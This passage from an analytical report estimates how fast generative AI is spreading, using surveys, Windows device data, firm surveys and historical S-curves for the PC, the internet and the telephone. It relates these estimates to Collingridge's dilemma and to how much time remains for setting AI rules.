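# How fast generative AI is spreading, and how long there is to set rules for it

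## What has to be estimated, and the terms used

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By August 2026, 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on a recurring national survey. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, the date on which *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) begins its case study. The last of the Act's main duties will apply on 2 August 2028, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act will therefore take more than seven years to go from proposal to full effect, whereas generative AI reached most working-age Americans less than four years after ChatGPT's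 release.

Writers on AI policy often conclude from such comparisons that time is running out. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), ends by warning that the window for shaping AI's effects "is rapidly narrowing". It doesn't specify when the window will close, which practice would become hard to change, or which rule would come too late. Without these details, nobody can check the warning or plan around it. An analyst can estimate all three, at least roughly, and then subtract to find the time left.

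### Adoption, depth and the S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. It is usually measured by the adoption rate, the share of a stated group that uses the technology under a stated definition of use. The rate depends on both the group and the definition. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the data series behind the 60.8 percent, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask employed people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then ask the same about life outside the job. They count anyone who says yes to either as a user. Counting only employed people who use it for work lowers the August 2026 rate to 40.5 percent.

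Depth of use is the share of people's time or work that the technology takes up. In the same month, American workers spent 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI. A five-minute daily habit is easier to change than a procedure a whole office depends on, so depth matters at least as much as the number of users in deciding when to set rules.

Adoption rarely grows by the same amount each year. In an invented village of 100 households, a trader starts selling an iron stove. Twenty households heat their homes some other way and will never want one. Two households own a stove at the end of 2030. Each year, every owner shows the stove to one household picked at random from the 80 that could use it, and that household buys one if it has none. At first, nearly every showing leads to a sale, and the number of owners almost doubles each year. Later, more of the showings go to households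 that already own a stove, and sales fall towards zero. The top row of figures gives the result in whole households. The bottom row follows the same rule in a village where only 40 households could use a stove.

| End of year | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 | 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 possible owners | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 27 | 45 | 65 | 77 | 80 |
| 40 possible owners | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 23 | 33 | 39 | 40 | 40 |

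Plotted on a graph, each row forms an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply in the middle and flattens at the top. The simplest mathematical version is the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional, as in the village, both to the number of owners and to the share of possible owners still without a stove. The ceiling is the level at which the curve flattens, the highest adoption rate the technology will reach. It is 80 percent in the first village and 40 percent in the second, yet after three years the two differ by a single stove, so early data are of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

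Griliches (1960) found the S-shape in the spread of hybrid corn, a new kind of seed, among American farmers, as well as in their purchases of harvesting machines and in doctors' use of new drugs. Griliches valued the S-shape because it summarizes a large body of data in three numbers: the starting date, the speed and the ceiling. For the corn curves, Stokey (2018) defines the starting date as the date of 10 percent penetration, which the first village passes during 2033.

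### A technology with many uses

Economists suspect that generative AI belongs to a small class of general-purpose technologies. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) lists three marks of such a technology: people adopt it widely, it spurs further inventions, and it keeps improving. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while it spreads, and the effect fades once the market is full, but a general-purpose technology continues to have effects after that. The OECD study *Is generative AI a general purpose technology* reviews the early evidence and finds that generative AI appears to show all three marks, but concludes only that it has "considerable potential to qualify".

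If that is right, generative AI could still be changing after its adoption curve flattens, because people who already use it would still be finding new uses. The overall adoption rate would combine many separate curves, for homework, customer service, programming and so on. A rule usually targets one of these practices, and each has its own adoption ceiling and becomes hard to change at its own time.

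### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, asked why societies so seldom steer a technology away from harm. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he began from. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. These conditions tend not to hold at the same time. While a technology is young, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Writers now call this Collingridge's dilemma.

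Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or leaded gasoline. Today everyone can see the harms, but changing the car means changing many other things that now depend on it. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect it with what the economist Brian Arthur called lock-in, where changing a practice costs so much that it persists even if a better one exists. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes how groups with a stake in a technology gather around it as it spreads and later obstruct control.

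The AI Act faced the early side of the dilemma. Its original scheme sorted AI systems into tiers of risk, but foundation models, the large general models underneath chatbots, did not fit because they make many applications possible without necessarily causing direct harm. Lawmakers had to add a clause for them midway through the negotiations. Reuel and Undheim argue that if these models had begun spreading rapidly after the Act became law, the Act might have been largely ineffective for them.

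The "pacing problem" is the mismatch between the speed of legal procedure and the speed of the technology. It often appears alongside Collingridge's dilemma, as in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which also cites the finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. The two problems are different, because a parliament that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem but would still face Collingridge's dilemma, since in the early years it would not know what to forbid.

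How much the dilemma constrains regulators is debatable. Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension is real but far from disabling. One reason is that a new technology can carry old risks, as when a new kind of factory emits familiar pollutants. In such cases regulation lagged and then caught up. The United States, for example, had millions of dirty cars on the road before it cleaned them up. Parson adds that this counts as success only where the environment can recover from the delay. Civil aviation and nuclear power are a different case. Their worst failures are hard to predict, but a limited number of competent operators run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

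Parson's list of hard cases includes risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. Generative AI fits both descriptions. But some of its harms, such as copyright infringement and impersonation, are old ones in a new form, and regulators need not wait years to learn what they look like. The dilemma is therefore much more severe for some practices than for others.

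Collingridge's 1980 book offers a remedy, which is to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct requires spending on monitoring and spare capacity, and that nobody can measure this cost early on, for the same reason that nobody can foresee the harms. Some ability to predict is therefore still necessary. Croy thinks it usually exists to some degree. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. This matters for the timing of rules because the speed at which control gets harder is one of the more predictable things about a technology, and it can be forecast without foreseeing the harms.

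### The window

The closing date of a practice is the date after which it counts as locked in. Lead time is the time from starting work on a rule to the day it binds in practice. (Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge used "long lead time" in another sense, as a trait of large, inflexible technologies such as nuclear power.) Two subtractions give the rest:

latest start date = closing date − lead time

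window = latest start date − today

A negative window means that the latest start date has already passed.

Suppose it is the end of 2031 and four households in the village have stoves. They run their chimneys out through a side wall, toward the neighbors, because that is cheap. The council wants chimneys to go through the roof. It judges that once about 45 households have built the cheap kind, rebuilding will cost more than the village can afford. On the first of the two curves, that happens at the end of 2035. The council needs three years to debate a bylaw, pass it and get people to obey it, so its latest start date is the end of 2032 and its window is one year.

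At that latest start date, eight households own a stove and few people have had smoke in their windows, so the council must begin when there is almost nothing to complain about. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The council also cannot tell which curve the village is on, because both curves are at eight households on that date. If only 40 households could ever use a stove, the village will never reach 45 and the closing date will never come.

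The council could use instruments other than the bylaw, and chimneys are only one of the practices involved. Owners also tip ash into the stream, a habit they can drop more easily, so the council puts the closing date for ash at the end of 2038.

| Practice | Instrument | Closing date | Lead time | Latest start date | Window from end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-wall chimneys | Village bylaw | End of 2035 | 3 years | End of 2032 | 1 year |
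| Side-wall chimneys | National building code | End of 2035 | 5 years | End of 2030 | −1 year |
| Side-wall chimneys | Manufacturer changes the chimney kit | End of 2035 | 6 months | Mid-2035 | 3.5 years |
| Ash in the stream | Village bylaw | End of 2038 | 3 years | End of 2035 | 4 years |

Each pairing of a practice with an instrument has its own window, so saying that "the window" for AI is open or shut has no clear meaning. A single statute can involve several windows. The AI Act's first prohibitions applied from February 2025, but its rules for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products don't apply until August 2028. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change a default setting for every user in one update, whereas a regulator has to consult, draft, adopt and enforce a rule. The company therefore has a longer window, but it may have less reason to use it. The central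 complaint of Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* is that the parties with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it.

Errors in the closing date and the lead time carry over into the window calculated from them. If the council's closing date could be wrong by two years in either direction and its lead time by one, the one-year window becomes a range from minus two years to four. Even that wide range has some use, because the council can see from it that waiting two years to see how things go may leave it too late to pass the bylaw.

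A regulator can wait for evidence of harm and still be in time only if the harm becomes visible before the latest start date. The timeline in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI built into robots and other machines, therefore helps by separating deployment, the visibility of effects and the response of institutions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, and the closing date and the lead time both depend on such decisions. A government can reduce the lead time by shortening its procedures, and it can push back the closing date by keeping a practice easy to change.

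The first step is to define what counts as using generative AI. The next steps are to compare its spread with that of earlier technologies, fit a curve and project it, and check how much of people's work has changed. After that, the task is to judge how long it will be before particular practices become hard to reverse, measure how long rules take to make, and subtract that from the time left. The last step is to decide, for each practice, whether to act early or wait.

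## Choosing what to count as use

Published adoption rates for 2026 run from about 18 percent to about 90 percent. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organization regularly uses AI in at least one business function. Both figures can be right because they cover different groups. Microsoft's estimate includes people with no internet connection, while 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

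Figures for firms are almost as far apart. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives, found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. Ramp, which handles other businesses' spending, sees payments for AI from 55.9 percent of its sample. The British government's survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), found 32 percent, up from 16 percent a year earlier. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) used the US Census Bureau's survey to calculate a rate of 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more staff. The same survey's rate for firms of all sizes is 24.6 percent, according to the table of Census results that accompanies Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

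| Source | Group | What counts as use | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64 worldwide | Used a generative AI product in the quarter, estimated from Windows data | January–March 2026 | 17.8% |
| Kent Applied, Census data | US firms with employees | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 21 September–4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Microsoft | Americans aged 15–64 | Used a generative AI product in the quarter, estimated from Windows data | January–March 2026 | 31.3% |
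| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | UK firms | Told a telephone interviewer that they use AI | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| Harvard University | Employed Americans aged 18–64 | Say they use generative AI for their job | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Willison, Census data | US firms with 250 or more staff | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% |
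| Benaich, Ramp data | US businesses in Ramp's sample | Paid for an AI product or service in the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Harvard University | Americans aged 18–64 | Say they use generative AI, at work or elsewhere | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Benaich, McKinsey data | Survey respondents in 97 countries | Say their organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

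The rows for firms cover AI in general, and the definition of AI in the Census question long included voice recognition. Only the rows for people cover generative AI alone.

### Asking people

The two Harvard rows come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which has run online since 2020. Its designers copy core sections of the government's labor surveys and weight the answers so the sample matches the country. The tracker pools nine waves with more than 40,000 respondents, or about 4,500 a wave.

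The survey's questions about use don't specify a time period. Someone who consults ChatGPT once a month will probably say yes, while someone who tried it twice in 2023 could answer either way. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), gives three versions of the RPS work rate for November 2025: 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35.2 percent had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it daily. Counting only people who used it in the previous week removes about one user in seven, while counting only daily users removes seven in ten.

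Naming the products in a survey can also raise the measured rate of use. *AI Usage in America* (2026), by the polling firm SSRS, found that 65 percent of American adults had used an AI platform in the past week. That is higher than the RPS rate, even though SSRS asked about a shorter period and included people over 64, who use AI less. SSRS asks about ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and others separately, which helps people remember what they have used. Some people who ask Meta AI a question in a messaging app may not think of that as using generative AI.

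The SSRS figure also comes from a smaller sample. PPC Land (2026) reports that SSRS surveyed 1,030 adults in May and 991 in February, when the figure was 52 percent. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points between samples of that size, so some of the 13-point rise is probably real. But the RPS figure rose by only about four points over roughly the same months.

In the RPS, the share of workers using generative AI for their job reached 45.2 percent in the spring of 2026 and then fell to 40.5 percent in August, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Chance alone would not usually produce a drop that large in samples of this size. Some workers may have stopped using it, or the August respondents may have differed from the spring ones in ways that the weights don't correct. One wave can't show which explanation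 is right, and either figure alone could be several points off the current rate.

Online surveys are also biased because they reach only people who are online and willing to answer surveys. Weighting by age or education removes only part of this bias. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reduced the willingness problem by using a panel from the polling company Ipsos, which recruits by sampling home addresses, so people can't simply volunteer. Epoch AI also told its 2,015 respondents at the start which products it meant by "AI service" and asked about their use in the past seven days.

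Some surveys measure AI use by household. In June 2025, the Census Bureau asked American adults whether anyone at home had used AI in the past two months, and 57 percent said yes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) opens by reporting that 57 percent of Americans had used AI tools, and only later explains that the question was about households. Adults who hadn't used AI themselves could answer yes if someone they lived with had, so the personal rate must be lower.

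### Counting devices

Microsoft bases its estimate on diagnostic data that Windows computers send to the company, rather than on a survey. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, calculate the share of users who visited any of a list of AI sites, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They multiply this share by an index of how common computers and tablets are in the country to estimate AI use on computers. To add phones, they assume that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same ratio as the country's web traffic. They then subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

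Suppose that 20 percent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and the index is 0.9. Then 18 percent of people use AI on a computer. If phones and computers carry equal web traffic, the method assigns another 18 percent to phones. It treats the two habits as independent, so 18 percent of 18 percent, or 3.2 percent, do both, and the final figure is 32.8 percent. These inputs are invented, though the result happens to be close to the American figure. If AI use were twice as common on phones as on computers, the same steps would give 47.5 percent. If exactly the same people used AI on both, the true rate would be 18 percent.

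Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about phones are "difficult to validate". They also expect more overlap than independence implies, which would make their total slightly too high.

Two further steps can mislead. Misra and colleagues drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, because infrequent users would pull the AI share down. That reason suggests the 90 minutes refers to time spent on the computer, not time spent with AI. If so, the filter raises the estimate rather than setting a strict minimum for AI use. The other step adjusts for people who refuse to send diagnostic data. Where refusals are more common than average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the world average. If the world average were 15 percent, a country with a raw share of 40 percent and half the usual consent rate would end up at 27.5 percent. The problem is greatest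 in parts of Europe, so the published rates for some high-use European countries are probably too low.

### Why the two American figures differ

Microsoft's figure for the United States was 33.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The RPS figure for that spring was 61.8 percent.

Age explains very little of the gap between the Microsoft and RPS rates. Microsoft counts people from age 15 and the RPS from 18, but even if no American aged 15 to 17 used AI, including them would lower the RPS rate only to about 58 percent. The time period doesn't explain much either, because Microsoft counts use at any time in the quarter, while SSRS found a rate of 65 percent counting only use within one week.

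Most of the gap must therefore come from how each method detects use. Microsoft records visits to AI sites from Windows computers and estimates the rest. If people use chatbots on their phones more than they do other websites, or mainly encounter AI inside other apps, its estimate is too low. The survey could overestimate use because it reaches only people who answer online questionnaires and counts any use, however slight. The survey is probably closer to the number of Americans who use generative AI at all, because SSRS found a similar level with a separate sample, while Microsoft's phone estimate relies on general web traffic.

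The two series are much closer on growth than on level. Microsoft's American rate was 26.3 percent in the first half of 2025, 28.3 percent in the second half, 31.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 33.0 percent in the second quarter. Each figure is between 0.51 and 0.54 times the RPS rate for the same period. An analyst can use either series to see how fast use is growing, but shouldn't take the starting point from one and the latest figure from the other.

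### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft's data cover far more countries than any survey in the table, which makes them the best available source on the gap between rich and poor countries. The Global North, roughly the richer countries, had a rate of 28.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, against 16.2 percent in the Global South. The gap has grown in every period since early 2025, from 9.8 points to 12.6. The United Arab Emirates, at 70.1 percent, and Singapore, at 63.4 percent, topped Microsoft's first-quarter list, and the United States came 21st.

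Microsoft attributes the gap to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. In the Global South 65.7 percent of people are online, compared with 90.1 percent in the Global North. Dividing the first-quarter adoption rates by these shares gives an adoption rate among people online of roughly 23 percent in the South and 31 percent in the North. Lack of internet access therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, but a gap remains among people who are online.

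Language may explain some of the rest. Japan's rate rose by 3.4 points in one quarter, more than three times the global pace, and Microsoft links the rise to models that had become much better at Japanese. Japan also introduced national AI policies around the same time, so the cause isn't certain.

The gap between the Global North and the Global South is widening in percentage points, but their proportional growth is similar. In the first quarter of 2026, the North gained 2.8 points and the South 1.3, which Microsoft describes as the North growing more than twice as fast. As a proportion of existing users, the gains were 11 percent and 9 percent, and in the second quarter the South's proportional gain was slightly larger. On an S-curve, a group that starts later falls further behind in points for some time even if it is following the same path.

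The method is also weakest in poor countries. Its computer index places each country on a scale from 0.1, for the country with the fewest computers, to 1, for the top tenth, and doesn't measure how many people own one. Where most people go online by phone, nearly the whole estimate depends on the traffic ratio. Misra and colleagues warn that data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The finding that richer countries use AI more is well supported, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between use and national income, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

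National averages hide differences almost as large. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts use at 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones. Use in rural America is therefore about the same as in the Global South. Policymakers who relied on the national rate to write a rule for rural schools or clinics would assume about twice as much use as there is.

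### Asking firms and tracking payments

A firm counts as one unit whether it has two employees or two hundred thousand. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the source of both Census rows in the table, covers 1.2 million firms in six groups. Every two weeks a different group of 200,000 receives the questionnaire, so each firm receives it every 12 weeks. In late 2025 about 20,000 firms answered each time, so the results could be biased if firms that use AI are more or less likely to reply.

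About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, according to Allen. Firms with 250 or more are 0.9 percent of the total but employ 56.2 percent of workers. The autumn 2026 rates by firm size average about 23 percent if every firm counts equally, and about 34 percent if firms are weighted by number of employees. The Bureau's researchers made the exact calculation for the winter of 2025–26 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and got 18 percent of firms and 32 percent by employment. The higher figure means that about a third of employees worked at a firm that used AI somewhere, not that a third of employees used it.

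Employment weights don't close the gap with surveys of executives. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior leaders, found in November 2025 that 78 percent of the workforce was at firms using AI. Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting probably account for a considerable share of the gap between that figure and the Census Bureau's 18 percent. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Most of the gap must therefore come from the question asked, who answers it and which kinds of firm take part.

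Yotzov and colleagues, including economists from the Atlanta Fed, argue that executives are best placed to know what their firm does. In the Census survey, 10 to 11 percent of respondents say they don't know, and they stay in the total, which lowers the reported rate of use. But Allen suggests that executives may overstate use because investors and boards now expect them to have an AI plan. Executives and Census respondents may both be unaware of staff who use a chatbot without permission, and only a survey of workers is likely to count them.

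The British survey, based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses, put use at 32 percent, compared with 17.5 to 19.8 percent in the Census data over the same months. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap alone doesn't show that British firms are ahead. But Microsoft's device data also put the United Kingdom above the United States, at 42.2 percent to 31.3 percent, so part of the lead may be real.

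McKinsey's 1,719 respondents are at the other extreme and tend to work for very large organizations. McKinsey weights their answers by each country's share of world output, which corrects for where they live but not for the size of their employers. It also counts a whole organization as a user if only one team is a regular user.

Each month, Ramp checks which businesses in its sample paid an AI company, so its figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The figure misses free tools, purchases made through other channels and AI features built into other software, and it includes businesses that pay for subscriptions nobody opens. More important, the sample consists only of Ramp's customers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarizes the index as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, which is hard to reconcile with a Census rate of about a quarter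 for AI use, free or paid.

### How the Census series broke twice

In September 2023 the Census Bureau started asking businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", and 3.7 percent said yes (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 about 10 percent did. The Bureau had chosen narrow wording to catch significant use, so a furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably answer no.

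In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of these data in which the rate for the largest firms appeared to slip from about 14 to 12 percent. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, a federal government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November then interrupted collection, before the Bureau could show whether the dip would last. When collection resumed on 17 November, the Bureau instead asked about AI "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3 percent.

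Almost all of that jump came from the wording. The old series had been rising by about four points a year, so two months of normal growth would have added less than one point. The jump also varied by industry. Allen reports that the rate rose by 47 percent in professional services but by 159 percent in manufacturing, where people may have used AI more in offices than on the production line.

Under the new question, the rate of use among firms with 250 or more staff rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. If there was a slowdown in 2025, it didn't last, but nobody can measure it by joining the two series.

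The other break followed Executive Order 14434, which the White House issued in September 2026. Since the collection that began on 19 October, the Bureau has asked whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with everyday tasks, such as marketing, coding, customer service and pricing.

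These two changes could have opposite effects on how many firms say yes. A shop owner with a chatbot subscription may not think of it as superintelligence, a word that usually means AI far beyond human ability. But the same owner may recognize "marketing" and not "natural language processing". If the effects roughly cancel, the series could look smooth even though different firms are saying yes.

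The first results show no obvious break. The last survey under the old name gave 24.6 percent, and the next two gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent. The rate had been rising by about half a point per survey since July, so the new figures are a little under one point below that trend. A shortfall this small doesn't show that the new wording lowered the rate, which had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys the previous winter with no change in wording. Because each group of firms answers every 12 weeks, the whole sample won't have seen the new question until the survey covering late December.

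Anyone using the Census data should therefore treat November 2025 to early October 2026 as one series, start another after it, and calculate growth rates only within a series. The survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 percent expected to, and the actual rate between May and July was 20.6 to 21.8 percent. Expectations had also been about right in the first half of 2025. Firms' answers can therefore give regulators roughly six months' warning of practices that spread through firms.

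### Matching the measure to the practice

The right measure counts the people or firms that do what a rule covers and whose behavior it would change. For a rule on how employers use AI to assess staff, a rate weighted by employment is a better start than a count of firms, because the number of workers affected matters most. An agency estimating how many firms it would have to inspect needs the count of firms. An agency worried about staff pasting confidential records into chatbots should ask workers, because their employers may not know. Payment data suit a rule about contract terms between AI companies and their business customers.

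The best measure is often a survey question about the practice itself. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what they use chatbots for. One in ten said emotional support, and 13 percent said news. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 4.5 percent said someone at home had used AI in place of hiring a person. Where nobody has asked about a practice, the overall adoption rate is only an upper limit, since nobody can get emotional support from a chatbot without using one.

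The choice of what to count as use can reverse a conclusion about timing. Suppose a legislature judges that emotional support from chatbots will become hard to change once 30 percent of adults rely on it. If it looks at the overall rate of generative AI use, 60.8 percent, it will think it is already too late. Pew's figure for emotional support is a third of the threshold, and the legislature would then need to know how quickly the practice is growing.

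## Comparing AI with electricity, computers, the internet and smartphones

It is hard to predict the rest of an S-curve from its early part, so forecasters compare new technologies with older ones whose curves are nearly complete. The comparison is fair only if they measure each technology in the same way and from an equivalent starting point, and both conditions are hard to meet.

### The personal computer and the internet

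Bick, Blandin and Deming designed their survey questions for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) to allow this comparison. They copied the wording from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly labor survey, which in October 1984 began asking people whether they directly used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. They replaced the computer with "Generative AI" and changed "at home" to "outside your job", so that using it on a phone on a bus would count. They then lined up the technologies by age instead of calendar year, counting from the launch of the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

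In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, 39.6 percent of working-age adults used generative AI. The PC had reached 20 percent after three years, and the internet had reached 20 percent after two. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) compares how long each took to reach about 40 percent, which was two years for AI, about five for the internet and about 12 for the PC.

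The comparison is closer for the PC than for the internet. The CPS didn't include a question about internet use until 2001, six years after the starting date, so the earlier internet figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU's estimates are based on subscriber data and cover people of all ages, even small children, which probably lowers the rate a little. The two series agree closely where they overlap, so the distortion is unlikely to be large.

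Nearly all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where 34 percent used AI at year two and 5 percent used a PC at year three. At work, the rates were 27 percent for AI and 25 percent for the PC. Bick and colleagues suggest that cost explains part of the difference, because a PC was expensive and ChatGPT was free. The two technologies attracted similar workers, and people with degrees were about twice as likely as others to use either one at work. The exception is gender, since men were more likely to use AI but women were more likely to use early PCs, when many secretaries used them.

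The finding about work in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) has changed since the first draft. The September 2024 abstract claimed only that AI as a whole had spread faster than the PC and the internet. The February 2025 revision added that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the PC, and the journal version changed this to "faster than".

Part of the reason is that the order of the survey questions changed, which altered the 2024 results, according to an editor's note to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. The revised rate of use at work for August 2024 is 33.3 percent, up from 28.1 percent, according to *AI Productivity Finally Hits the Real Economy*, a summary of the tracker by the business-coaching firm Vistage. But Bick and colleagues already had the new figures in their October 2025 revision and still wrote "as fast as". The journal abstract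 reports the same figures, so the last change in the claim came from a different judgment about the same data.

The newer wording fits better. AI's 33 percent at year two is eight points above the PC's 25 percent at year three. Reordering the survey questions moved the AI figure by five points, so an eight-point gap isn't overwhelming. But by November 2025, when ChatGPT was three years old, the same survey found 40.7 percent of workers using AI for their job. That is almost 16 points above the PC at about the same age, which is too large a gap for question order to explain.

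Other publications repeat the comparison, sometimes without stating its limits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53 percent "population-level adoption" within three years, faster than the PC or the internet. The 53 percent covers Americans aged 18 to 64. The same highlight puts the United States at 28.3 percent, which is Microsoft's figure from Windows data. A reader who takes both figures at face value would conclude that the United States is far behind a world average of 53 percent.

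### Longer histories

The telephone and electricity have much longer records. The table shows the number of calendar years from each technology's launch to the year its US adoption rate passed 10, 50 and 70 percent.

| Technology | Year zero | What the series counts | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876, Bell's patent | Households with service | About 28 | 70 | 79 |
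| Electricity | 1882, first central power station | Homes with electricity | More than 18 | About 42 | About 48 |
| Personal computer | 1981, IBM PC | Households with a computer | About 4 | 19 | About 26 |
| Internet | 1995, commercial traffic | Households using the internet | 2 or less | 6 | 15 |
| Smartphone | 2007, iPhone | Urban and suburban adults | No figure | Under 12 | Under 12 |
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | Adults aged 18–64 who use it | Under 2 | About 2.3 | Not yet reached |

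The telephone figures come from *Selected Communications Media*, a Census Bureau table that starts in 1920. The date for 10 percent, about 1904, is inferred. Telephones reached 90 percent of households in 1970, and Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) says the climb from about 10 percent took 66 years. The same article puts smartphone adoption at close to 85 percent of urban and suburban adults by 2019, which gives only the latest possible dates for earlier milestones.

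The PC and internet figures come from Infoplease's *U.S. Households with Computers and Internet Use, 1984–2014*, which reproduces CPS data. The electricity row is the weakest. It relies on Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study guide that puts the share of homes with electricity at 35 percent in 1920 and 68 percent in 1929. A straight line between those figures crosses 50 percent in 1924. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports electric lights in 78.7 percent of occupied homes in 1940, which is consistent with the study guide's figures.

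The AI row uses the revised survey results. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that adoption rose 10 percentage points in a year to 54.6 percent in August 2025, so it was 44.6 percent a year earlier. If adoption rose steadily, it passed 50 percent around March 2025.

Not every curve in the table rose steadily. The share of households with a telephone fell from 41.6 percent in 1929 to 31.3 percent in 1933, as the Depression deepened, and didn't pass its 1929 peak until 1942. That drop is equivalent to about a quarter of the homes with a phone in 1929 giving it up. Families paid for telephone service monthly and could cancel it.

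Countries also start using a technology at different times. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. With generative AI, this delay has almost disappeared. Microsoft estimated that use in the Global South had already reached 16.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. Because generative AI arrived nearly everywhere at once, rich and poor countries now differ mainly in how many people use it.

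### Epoch AI's trend

If newer technologies generally spread faster, AI's speed may simply fit the historical pattern. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* tests this by fitting a trend to a well-known chart of American household technologies by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig. On that trend, the time to reach 70 percent of households fell from around 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to around 17 years for one introduced in 2000. Extending the trend lines to 2022 gives 8 years to reach 10 percent of households, 10.5 to reach 30 percent, 12 to reach 50 percent and 13 to reach 70 percent.

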